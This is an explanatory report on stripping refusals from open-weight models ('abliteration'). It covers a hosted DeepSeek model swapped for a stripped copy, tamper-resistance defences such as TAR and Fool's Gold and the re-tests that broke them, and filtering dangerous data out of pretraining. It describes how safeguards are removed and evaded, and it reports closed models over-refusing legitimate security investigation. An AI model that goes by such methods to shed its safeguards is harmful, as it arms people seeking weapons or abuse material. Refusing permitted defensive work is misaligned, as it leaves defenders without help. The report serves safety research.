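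Kimi K3 was still well behind on harder tasks. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 cases, while the best closed models, with their makers' external safeguards turned off, did so in 20 on average.

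More recent estimates of the lag vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scores about the same as closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days open-weight models took to reach an earlier frontier score, and on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the lag for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could grow to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and on copying from closed models.

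None of these figures measures ability in biology, the field in which gpt-oss came closest to High, and AISI warns against extending its cybersecurity results to other abilities. The dates are still a reason for concern, because OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. If open models are behind by as much as nine months in biology too, the strongest of them would have reached that level by about April 2026. Only tests like OpenAI's, run on each new model with its refusals removed, could show whether they have.

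## Stripped copies in use in 2026, and the swapped DeepSeek model

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals in order to measure a risk, and the Palisade researchers kept their stripped models private. By 2026 anyone could download a stripped model for free, or make one with software that automates abliteration. In November someone used a ready-made stripped copy to replace a model that a company was running for its customers.

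### Removal in minutes

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a publicly available program to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times also ran the report, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, as many as the Llama 3 model that Volkov took 45 minutes to fine-tune in 2024. The stripped copy answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a poison. The newspaper also tested altered models with Alice, a company that sells AI security services. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma 3, answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

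*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a larger test that the company Alice had already run. Alice used an automated program to strip the safety training from six models, then sent them 110 dangerous requests about weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and extremism. The original models consistently refused. The stripped copies answered 96% to 100% of the requests, and Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing all of them to answering all of them.

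Orr, Alice's chief technology officer, concludes that the strength of a model's original safety training seems to make no difference to how well it resists abliteration. Six models and one program are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is worse for developers than the one from 2024, when the edited Llama 2-Chat 70B still did not give harmful answers to more than a third of HarmBench requests. Alice reported how often the models complied but not whether their answers were correct, so the test did not establish Orr's further claim that any teenager can now get detailed instructions for making drugs or bombs.

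Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do what once took a senior employee of a leading AI laboratory. That is plausible for small models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes even when each weight is stored in half a byte, and a laptop at that price has less memory than that.

### What the counts show

The program's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its 2025 release, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own claims, and he has an interest in the program's reputation. If he is right about Gemma 4, the delay has shrunk since 2024, when Volkov counted 20 days before a good stripped version of Llama 3 70B appeared.

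*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, said that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 by searching the site for "abliterated". The NPR report also cites research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those on the site that people stripped by other methods. The usual method has changed since 2023, when hobbyists made uncensored models by leaving refusals out of the training examples.

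A search for one word gives a rough count, because it misses stripped models published under other names and can count a model several times if people republish it in different compressed formats. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, treats finding them among the many models on sites like Hugging Face as a research problem in itself. It traces which models people fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others, and which data they used.

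Download counts are even harder to interpret. The developer's figures average about 3,700 downloads per model, but one person may download a model many times, and automated systems do too. The total also doesn't measure intent. If one download in a thousand came from someone planning a crime, 13 million downloads would include 13,000 such downloads, but at one in a million there would be only 13. No published evidence shows which share is closer to the truth, because private use leaves no record, as with LLaMA in 2023.

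The evidence of use is therefore anecdotal. WXXI News reports that several people on X said they had generated pornography with abliterated models. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls got a recommendation for the same program that the Financial Times used. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have researched explosives for an attack on a building with an "uncensored" AI. That person may have been boasting, and the word "uncensored" doesn't show which model they used or how it had been altered.

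Many people who use stripped models have no harmful plans. Tom's Hardware reports that the YouTuber PewDiePie released an assistant for home computers, based on a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, that is meant to search the web and handle email and calendars privately. He used automated abliteration to remove the model's refusals. He said he drew the line at harm to the user or to others and, on his lawyer's advice, described the model as "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". Tom's Hardware found the model's actual limits unclear. Once a model's refusals are removed, little in its weights enforces such a line unless its maker trains some refusals back in.

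### The rules of the sites that host them

Hugging Face can remove stripped models. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. It also requires users to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload content that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can delete content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas also lists a clause that lets the company restrict a model case by case, even if the model doesn't clearly break a listed rule.

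The duty to reduce risk seems to apply to a model like the altered Gemma 3, which wrote the kind of material the policy names. Yet thousands of abliterated models remained on the site, so Hugging Face evidently does not treat removing refusals as a breach in itself. According to WXXI News, which cites the International AI Safety Report, hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Such limits would not cover most stripped models, because they are general assistants with only their refusals removed.

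Enforcement has also been slow where the harm was plainer. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face hosted thousands of models for generating images of real people, made without their consent and in many cases clearly meant for sexual pictures. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still available more than a week later. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the company says it removes models that breach its policies, but that people have reported uploads that can generate non-consensual and other harmful material.

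GitHub, which hosts the program itself, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment. Alice gave its findings to the newspaper without first telling any of the three companies, so they had little time to prepare an answer.

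On 22 April 2026, NCITE (2026) gave members of Congress a live demonstration of how people can exploit "jailbroken" AI. Stripped models are free on ordinary public websites, though WXXI News quotes one of the members, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, as frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market". Taking the models down would have limited effect, because people could share them by torrent, as they did with LLaMA in 2023, and the program's developer told NPR he was working to keep it available if the big sites began removing stripped models.

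### The swap at Prime Intellect

Everyone in these cases chose a stripped model, but in November 2026 some of Prime Intellect's customers received one without knowing it. The company runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. One of these models was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) had announced on 10 September. It has 552 billion weights but uses only 8 to 16 billion of them for each token.

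Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), published on 19 November, reports that an intruder replaced a running copy of the model, which was answering customers' requests, with an abliterated version. The replacement answered requests for 53 hours and 11 minutes, from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November. The intruder left the surrounding software settings unchanged.

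The intruder did not need to know how to remove refusals, because someone else had already published stripped weights for this model within two months of DeepSeek's announcement. The model is more than four times as large as the biggest one Russinovich tested. Prime Intellect later tested the replacement on three lists of harmful requests.

| Test set | Requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the replacement |
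|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 (98%) | 1 (1%) |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 (97%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 (82.5%) | 0 |

Across the three lists, refusals fell from 600 of 653 requests to 3. Prime Intellect also tested the replacement on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, and τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use software tools and follow rules while doing a job. The company reported that results on both were "unaffected" but did not publish the scores.

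Prime Intellect had an interest in reassuring customers that answer quality had not suffered, but no reason to exaggerate the loss of refusals, so its figures are good evidence that abliteration can remove almost all refusals from a model of this size. Like Alice's figures, they measure only the model's willingness to answer harmful requests. But since the model kept its general skills, there is little reason to think that its harmful answers were gibberish.

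Prime Intellect has not said how it noticed the swap. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, an article on a small technology news site, reports that the news became public when a customer posted an email from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to companies like Prime Intellect. OpenRouter had emailed the people affected, attributing the swap to "an attacker with administrative access". Faisal adds that traffic began moving back to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November, about an hour before the replacement stopped answering, and that Prime Intellect took the whole cluster of machines out of service on 13 November. None of these details is in Prime Intellect's notice.

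The company has also not disclosed how the intruder got in, what the intruder wanted, or how many requests the replacement answered. It found no evidence that the intruder had recorded customers' requests, altered other models or obtained any keys. It said it had recovered every version of a proxy program that the intruder had placed in the path of the traffic, and that none read or passed on the content of requests.

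Prime Intellect does not log requests, which protects its customers' privacy but prevents the company from checking past answers for harmful content. It contacted the affected customers and recommended that those who relied on the model's refusals review the model's answers from those two days, which they can do only if they kept their own records. A business that used the model in a homework helper or customer-service chat would have had the most to check.

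### Why tests of ability missed the change

A customer who ran GPQA Diamond on the replacement would have seen nothing wrong, because abliteration barely changes a model's answers to harmless questions. The τ-bench result is more surprising, because that test involves following rules. But its rules concern the task, such as which refunds a shop assistant may give, and a model can follow them even if it no longer refuses to help with crimes. Good scores on such tests are therefore no evidence that a model has kept its safety training.

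Checking refusals directly takes very little. Suppose a customer sends the service five requests like those in StrongREJECT every hour and raises an alarm if it refuses fewer than three. Let *p* be the chance that the model refuses one request, and assume that the replies are independent. The chance that it refuses at least three of the five is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The first check to reach the replacement would almost certainly have exposed it, because its *p* was 2/313, or 0.0064, and it would pass only about once in 390,000 attempts. The original's *p* was 304/313, or 0.971, so it would fail by chance about once in 4,400 attempts, or one false alarm every six months at one check an hour.

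Such a check could miss the altered model. The notice refers to "a deployment" behind the service, so there may have been others, and a customer's five requests might have gone to an unaltered copy. An intruder who controls the traffic could also learn to recognise a fixed list of test requests and pass them to the original model, so the customer would have to keep changing them. The company that runs the model can check more reliably by computing a short digital fingerprint of the weights in use and comparing it with that of the published file, since changing any weight changes the fingerprint. Customers cannot do this because they never see the weights.

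### The case for stripped models and the case against

Defenders of stripped models point out that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

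This is strong evidence that over-refusal can hurt defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that defenders need stripped models, because CBS News does not report that anyone had removed the refusals from the models Hugging Face used. An unaltered open-weight model may have been enough, since AISI's testers had little trouble with refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Some work seems to need a model that never refuses a request. Security teams want to imitate attackers so they can practise defending against them, and companies want to test how their own AI agents respond to a malicious one. Schwartz, whose company warns about stripped models, told NPR that they are useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said the police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

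The developer of the stripping program also makes a political argument. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate", and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He compares a model to a search engine, which criminals also use. The comparison leaves out how a model responds to its user. Hunter worried less about the information stripped models give than about their cheerful tone, since some praise a user's plan to build a bomb. He fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

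In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, from which many of the signatories benefit. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use, and that openness lets people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied within days that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

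Even if defenders need open models, they may not need stripped ones, because abliteration removes refusals on every subject. A security engineer who wants help analyzing malware gets a model that will also help with a nerve agent. Fine-tuning a model for the engineer's task is narrower. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they prefer it, while others see value in stripped models for advanced testing, according to SC Media.

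SC Media reports on a start-up that sells access to stripped models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser. Customers don't need their own hardware, so even the largest models are no longer too big for hobbyists to use. A service like this can also have safeguards outside the model. The start-up offers a filter that customers can set up themselves and is working on ways to prevent violence. It has not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it can't reliably tell defenders from attackers.

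## Training refusals to survive tampering

Once a developer has published a model or a thief has copied it, the only safeguards left are those in the weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make these safeguards last by training models to resist later retraining or editing. Several groups have reported success, but other researchers who re-tested the best-known methods defeated them, often with small variations on attacks that the original groups had already tried.

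### Self-destructing models

In 2023 Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models". Ordinary safety training shapes how a model answers requests. Henderson's team also wanted to make it slow and expensive for anyone to train the model on a harmful task. They used meta-learning, in which a developer simulates future training and adjusts the starting weights based on the results. Researchers normally use meta-learning to help models learn new tasks quickly, but Henderson's team used it to make harmful tasks harder to learn. They worked with BERT-style models, an older kind that analyses text and does not hold conversations.

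In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a modern chat model, Llama 3 8B, using a method they call TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR is meant to resist an attacker who has all the weights and fine-tunes them on a limited compute budget, such as 500 steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples. The budget must be far below the compute needed for pretraining, since an attacker with that much compute could train their own model without safeguards.

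### How TAR works

TAR has two phases. The first adds an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For example, to hide knowledge of a dangerous subject, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model until text on that subject produced random internal activations. This phase alone cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Fine-tuning attacks brought it back up to 61.6% on average.

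The second phase simulates those attacks. The training program fine-tunes the current weights on the dangerous subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At intervals, it measures the attack's progress and calculates which change to the attacked weights would have made the attack less successful. It then applies that change to the weights from before the attack, along with a second correction that protects the model's ordinary abilities. For the knowledge safeguards, the team ran this cycle 750 times, for a total of 48,000 simulated attack steps.

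In symbols, let *θ* be the model's weights and attack(*θ*) the weights after a simulated attack. Let *T* measure how well the attack worked, and *R* how much ordinary ability the model has lost. TAR looks for the weights that minimise

λ₁ × E[*T*(attack(*θ*))] + λ₂ × *R*(*θ*),

where E is the average over many simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. *R* adds the model's error in predicting ordinary text to the squared distance between its internal numbers and those of the model before the rehearsals began.

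Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 1. One version of the model has *T* = 0.9 and *R* = 1.0, for a total of 4.6. Another has *T* = 0.3 and *R* = 1.8, for a total of 3.0. Training favours the second version because its total is lower, although it is worse at ordinary work. Raising λ₂ would preserve more ordinary ability but reduce resistance to tampering.

The choice of *T* made a large difference. Henderson's team had tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so an attacker only had to keep training. They got better results by training the attacked model to spread its next-word predictions as evenly as possible, which kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals they used a different *T*, which is low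 when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

### Reported resistance and its price

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each protected model, most of them 500 steps long. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Original model | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | Ordinary questions, original and with TAR |
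|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3, then 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2, then 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2, then 60.7 |

The biosecurity result is the most impressive, because the original model had the most knowledge of that subject and attacks on every rival method restored accuracy to at least 61% on average. The protection lowered scores on ordinary questions by an average of 10.6 points. The protected model could still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its biosecurity score by only 2.

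TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. TAR, the best-known method for making safeguards last, therefore prevented fewer than one in eight of the harmful answers an attacker would otherwise have got. It also lowered the model's conversation score, as graded by another language model, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

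Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that someone can eventually get round any such defence. They also warn that TAR could make a model harder for honest users to adapt. When TAR defeats an attack, the model's general ability drops too, so a hospital might damage its own copy if its training data happened to include material that TAR guards against.

### Independent re-tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the biosecurity version of TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first repeated three of the original attacks with the original software and settings, running each five times and changing only the random order of the training examples. The first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack reached more than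 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

They found the same weakness in RepNoise, an earlier defence for Llama 2-Chat 7B that also pushes the model's internal response to harmful material towards noise. RepNoise's developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code presented the examples in the same order every time. With the order shuffled, some runs at two of the three settings made the model about as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack.

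Changing other details also helped the attacker. Qi and colleagues got more reliable attacks by switching to widely used training software. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, also largely broke TAR, as the original paper had reported without emphasis. An earlier version of the protected model scored near chance on the standard biosecurity test, but above 45% when the testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

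Harmless training data largely undid both defences. Training on a hundred harmless examples brought back most of the harmful answers in a model protected with RepNoise, and training a TAR-protected model on text it was supposed to remember restored most of its biosecurity score. The data contained nothing about the harmful subjects, so it couldn't have taught them to the models, and the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

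Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to two errors and corrected their paper. Their supposedly harmless training data had contained a good deal of material on dangerous subjects, and a bug in a software library meant that their tests used only orderings of examples that had already appeared in training. The first version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. In the corrected version, protection held consistently for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000, the length Qi and colleagues had used. Someone with the weights can run 1,000 steps almost as easily as 500.

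In *TAMPERBENCH* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues extended the testing to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of them versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 variations of each on every model. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's method, which rewards specific and convincing harmful answers. To avoid counting attacks that ruined the model as successes, they rejected any that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by more than a tenth. On every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74.

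TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from incorrectly formatted answers and the rest from wrong answers. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model had lost most of its measurable knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues reported a much smaller loss, on an easier test.

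Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, and those models still gave harmful answers after being attacked. In a smaller test, larger models showed no sign of resisting attacks better. After one kind of attack, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 for harmfulness and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83.

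These tests covered only defences that try to preserve refusals, and most of the models were small. Within those limits, they are the best evidence that no current method of this kind lasts.

### Attacks without training

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but someone with the weights can also use abliteration, which involves no training, or write the opening words of the model's answer. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is therefore an incomplete test of tamper resistance.

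Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried both methods on TAR and on SEAM, a 2025 defence meant to make a model self-destruct when an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful data. SEAM trains the model so that changes which improve its harmful answers point in the opposite direction from changes which improve its ordinary answers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three lists of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

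| List of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, then 85% | 2%, then 73% | 5%, then 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, then 97% | 0%, then 96% | 4%, then 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, then 97% | 1%, then 93% | 29%, then 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although TAR on HarmBench started at 29%. The 16% figure comes from a TAR version of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Writing the opening words was much weaker, raising the protected 8B models' rates by at most nine points, though the team used one fixed phrase and did not try to improve it.

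SEAM is designed to make the model self-destruct when an attacker trains it, so this never happened. TAR did better, but its protected model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM. TAR may have seemed resistant partly because the damaged model gives poor answers.

The success rates overstate what an attacker could get from a single edited model, because the team made up to 96 differently edited copies of each model and counted a request as answered if any copy answered it. When the team used other requests to choose one edit in advance, SEAM's rates were 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. With five edits, the HarmBench rate reached 90%.

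Some of the TAR figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives 33% for TAR on HarmBench in one place and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same search. In a separate experiment on the same model and the BeaverTails list, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time rather than 26%. The evidence that abliteration gets past SEAM is strong, but how well TAR resists it is uncertain.

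All these defences failed for the same general reason: they blocked the attacks their designers had trained against but left the harmful knowledge in the weights.

### Rehearsing abliteration

Kuo and colleagues responded to their own attack with abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which applies TAR's approach to a different threat. At each step, the training program abliterates a temporary copy of the model, measures how readily the copy produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights so that an abliterated copy would produce them less readily. A second term in the training objective teaches the model to keep refusing.

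On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall result in the study, lowering the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration. Abliteration, the easier method, would still get harmful answers to two-thirds of the requests.

On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, ART raised the share of harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to a model that already had TAR lowered the share from 13.5% to 5%, so the effect depends on what else the developer has done. Someone using an assistant for ordinary work would notice if it refused one in nine harmless requests. They might then look for a version with the refusals removed, which would defeat the purpose of the training.

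### Giving the attacker wrong answers

In August 2026 Russinovich proposed Fool's Gold, a defence that trains a model to behave normally as long as its refusals are intact and to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous questions once someone has abliterated it. Network administrators have long used decoys in this way, for example by planting false documents for intruders to steal. The defence does not try to prevent refusal removal.

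The abliterated model creates the decoys by answering dangerous chemical and biological requests, then rewriting each answer with one critical detail changed so that the procedure reads the same but fails. Training simulates abliteration and teaches the model to produce these altered answers under that condition. Separate terms in the objective train the unedited model to keep its original refusals and ordinary behaviour.

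Russinovich tested whether a model's behaviour can depend on the attack in this way, using a harmless marker phrase in place of the false answers. A model trained under simulated abliteration produced the phrase in 0.55% of its replies before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. A model trained to say the phrase without the simulation produced it in 78% of its replies before the attack and almost never afterwards.

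He then applied the full method to eight models, with up to 122 billion weights, and abliterated each one afresh. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. In those seven, between 51% and 90% of answers to dangerous requests outside the training set contained an error that an automatic judge considered fatal to the procedure, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in abliterated models without the defence. These figures imply that at least one undefended model made such errors in 24% or more of its answers, so a stripped model's instructions can be unreliable even without the defence.

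An attacker can ask the same question many times and keep the details that most answers share. With 64 answers per question, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions on Qwen3-14B. It worked much more often on some other models, including Qwen3.5-27B. An attacker who could check every detail, but did not already know the right ones, would have recovered a correct procedure for 41.7% of the questions on Qwen3-14B. The defence is therefore strongest against people who know little and cannot test what they are told, who are also the people a willing chatbot would otherwise help most.

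Fool's Gold also does not stop jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged, and it fails if the attacker can get the original model without the defence. It therefore cannot protect models whose undefended versions are already public, such as Llama 3. It could protect a stolen closed model if the thief did not also take an undefended copy.

An ordinary user of the released model should notice little difference, since Russinovich required its refusals, harmless answers and general skills to stay within set limits. But the method can harm people who remove refusals for legitimate reasons. A toxicologist who removes the refusals because the model keeps declining questions about poisons could get a wrong dose, with no sign that it was wrong.

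A false instruction could also injure the person who follows it, or their neighbours, in a way that the correct one would not. Russinovich says that safe use would need closer supervision of the decoys than he established, and he leaves open how to design decoys that fail harmlessly. Casper and colleagues raise the related concern that teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous subjects can also alter other things it knows.

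### Why defenders have the harder task

Makers of physical safes also face attackers with many tools, and they limit what they promise. Qi and colleagues give the example of a TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That is useful to a shop whose alarm brings the police within that time. But someone who has a model on their own computer can attack it for as long as they like, with any tool, including ones invented years later.

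The defender's real result is therefore the worst one over every possible attack, not the average over those tested. If *s*(*a*) is how safe the model remains after attack *a*, the number that matters is

min *s*(*a*), over all attacks *a*.

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 26 attacks on a protected model. The model scores 28% on questions about weapons after 24 of them and 65% after the other two. The average is 30.8%, which looks close to guessing. But an attacker who finds either of the two effective methods gets a model that scores 65%, and can share the result so that others don't have to search for it.

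Attackers also benefit from random variation between runs. If an attack works in only three runs out of ten, a developer who tests it once will probably conclude that the defence holds. An attacker who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once. Qi and colleagues exposed this problem by running each attack five times.

Testing more attacks helps, but it takes many trials and never covers every attack. The main TamperBench experiment alone required up to 7,560 trials (21 models, nine attacks and 40 variations). Casper and colleagues list other ways of changing a model that researchers have yet to test systematically against these defences, such as merging it with another model or training a new model on its output.

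Tamirisa and colleagues showed that a developer can repair a known weakness. One kind of attack restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% in an early version of TAR. After they added that attack to the ones simulated in training, it restored accuracy to only 29.7%. But a developer can't repair copies of the weights that other people already have, so the fix protects only later models.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers have so far confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps. They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Teams spent $200 on removing refusals in 2023, and an individual could still afford an attack that needed ten times as much computing.

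The same methods may be better at preventing accidental loss of safety training. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, as might happen if a company chose its data carelessly. This attack raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score to 0.56 without a defence, but only to 0.07 with Booster, a defence the team had tuned against this attack. On Llama 3 8B, the tuned Booster helped much less, and the score was 0.41 with it and 0.56 without. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences the team tuned left a score of at least 0.82.

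Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection would require removing harmful knowledge from the model, since a model that only refuses to share it can be made to share it. Training a finished model to forget has not achieved this, so some developers now try to keep the knowledge out by filtering the pretraining data.

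## Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text limits what a model can reveal even after someone removes its refusals. The main public test of this is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

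### How the filter worked

The team wanted models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal. They began with 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology, which other researchers had collected alongside WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. A language model listed terms from these documents that indicated risky biology, and a program searched the training data for them. Almost 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks.

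The strict filter discarded every document that the word search flagged. A finer filter sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to separate those on dangerous biology from those that only share its vocabulary, as a hospital leaflet might. In the last stage of training, the word search flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those.

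Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the total computation. The filtering run used 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, which would cost under $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and they check which answer it rates as most likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test.

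| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, with the classifier in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, choices shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Risky biology, choices hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, the general exam | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden. With the choices shown, they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, perhaps because some cues in the answers remained. General ability hardly changed. One filtered model beat the unfiltered one on average, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

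These models were weak, however. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, scored 68% on MMLU in tests by Kuo and colleagues. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biology test and used its remaining compute for filtering experiments. The results therefore can't show how much filtering would reduce the capabilities of a model near the frontier.

### Attacks on the filtered models

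The team then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents, the material the filter was designed to exclude. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps, and TAR's protection was already unreliable at 1,000.

The filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison except one, which used an attack that alters a model's internal numbers while it runs. That attack worked surprisingly well when the answer choices were shown but failed when they were hidden, so the team suspects that it brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

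The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is still a modest amount of training. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the models' pretraining data.

### Deleting knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge from a model that already has it. It would be more convenient for developers than filtering, because they could apply it to a finished model without repeating pretraining. One common method, circuit breaking, trains small add-ons that keep the model's internal response to ordinary text unchanged and push its response to dangerous text in an unrelated direction.

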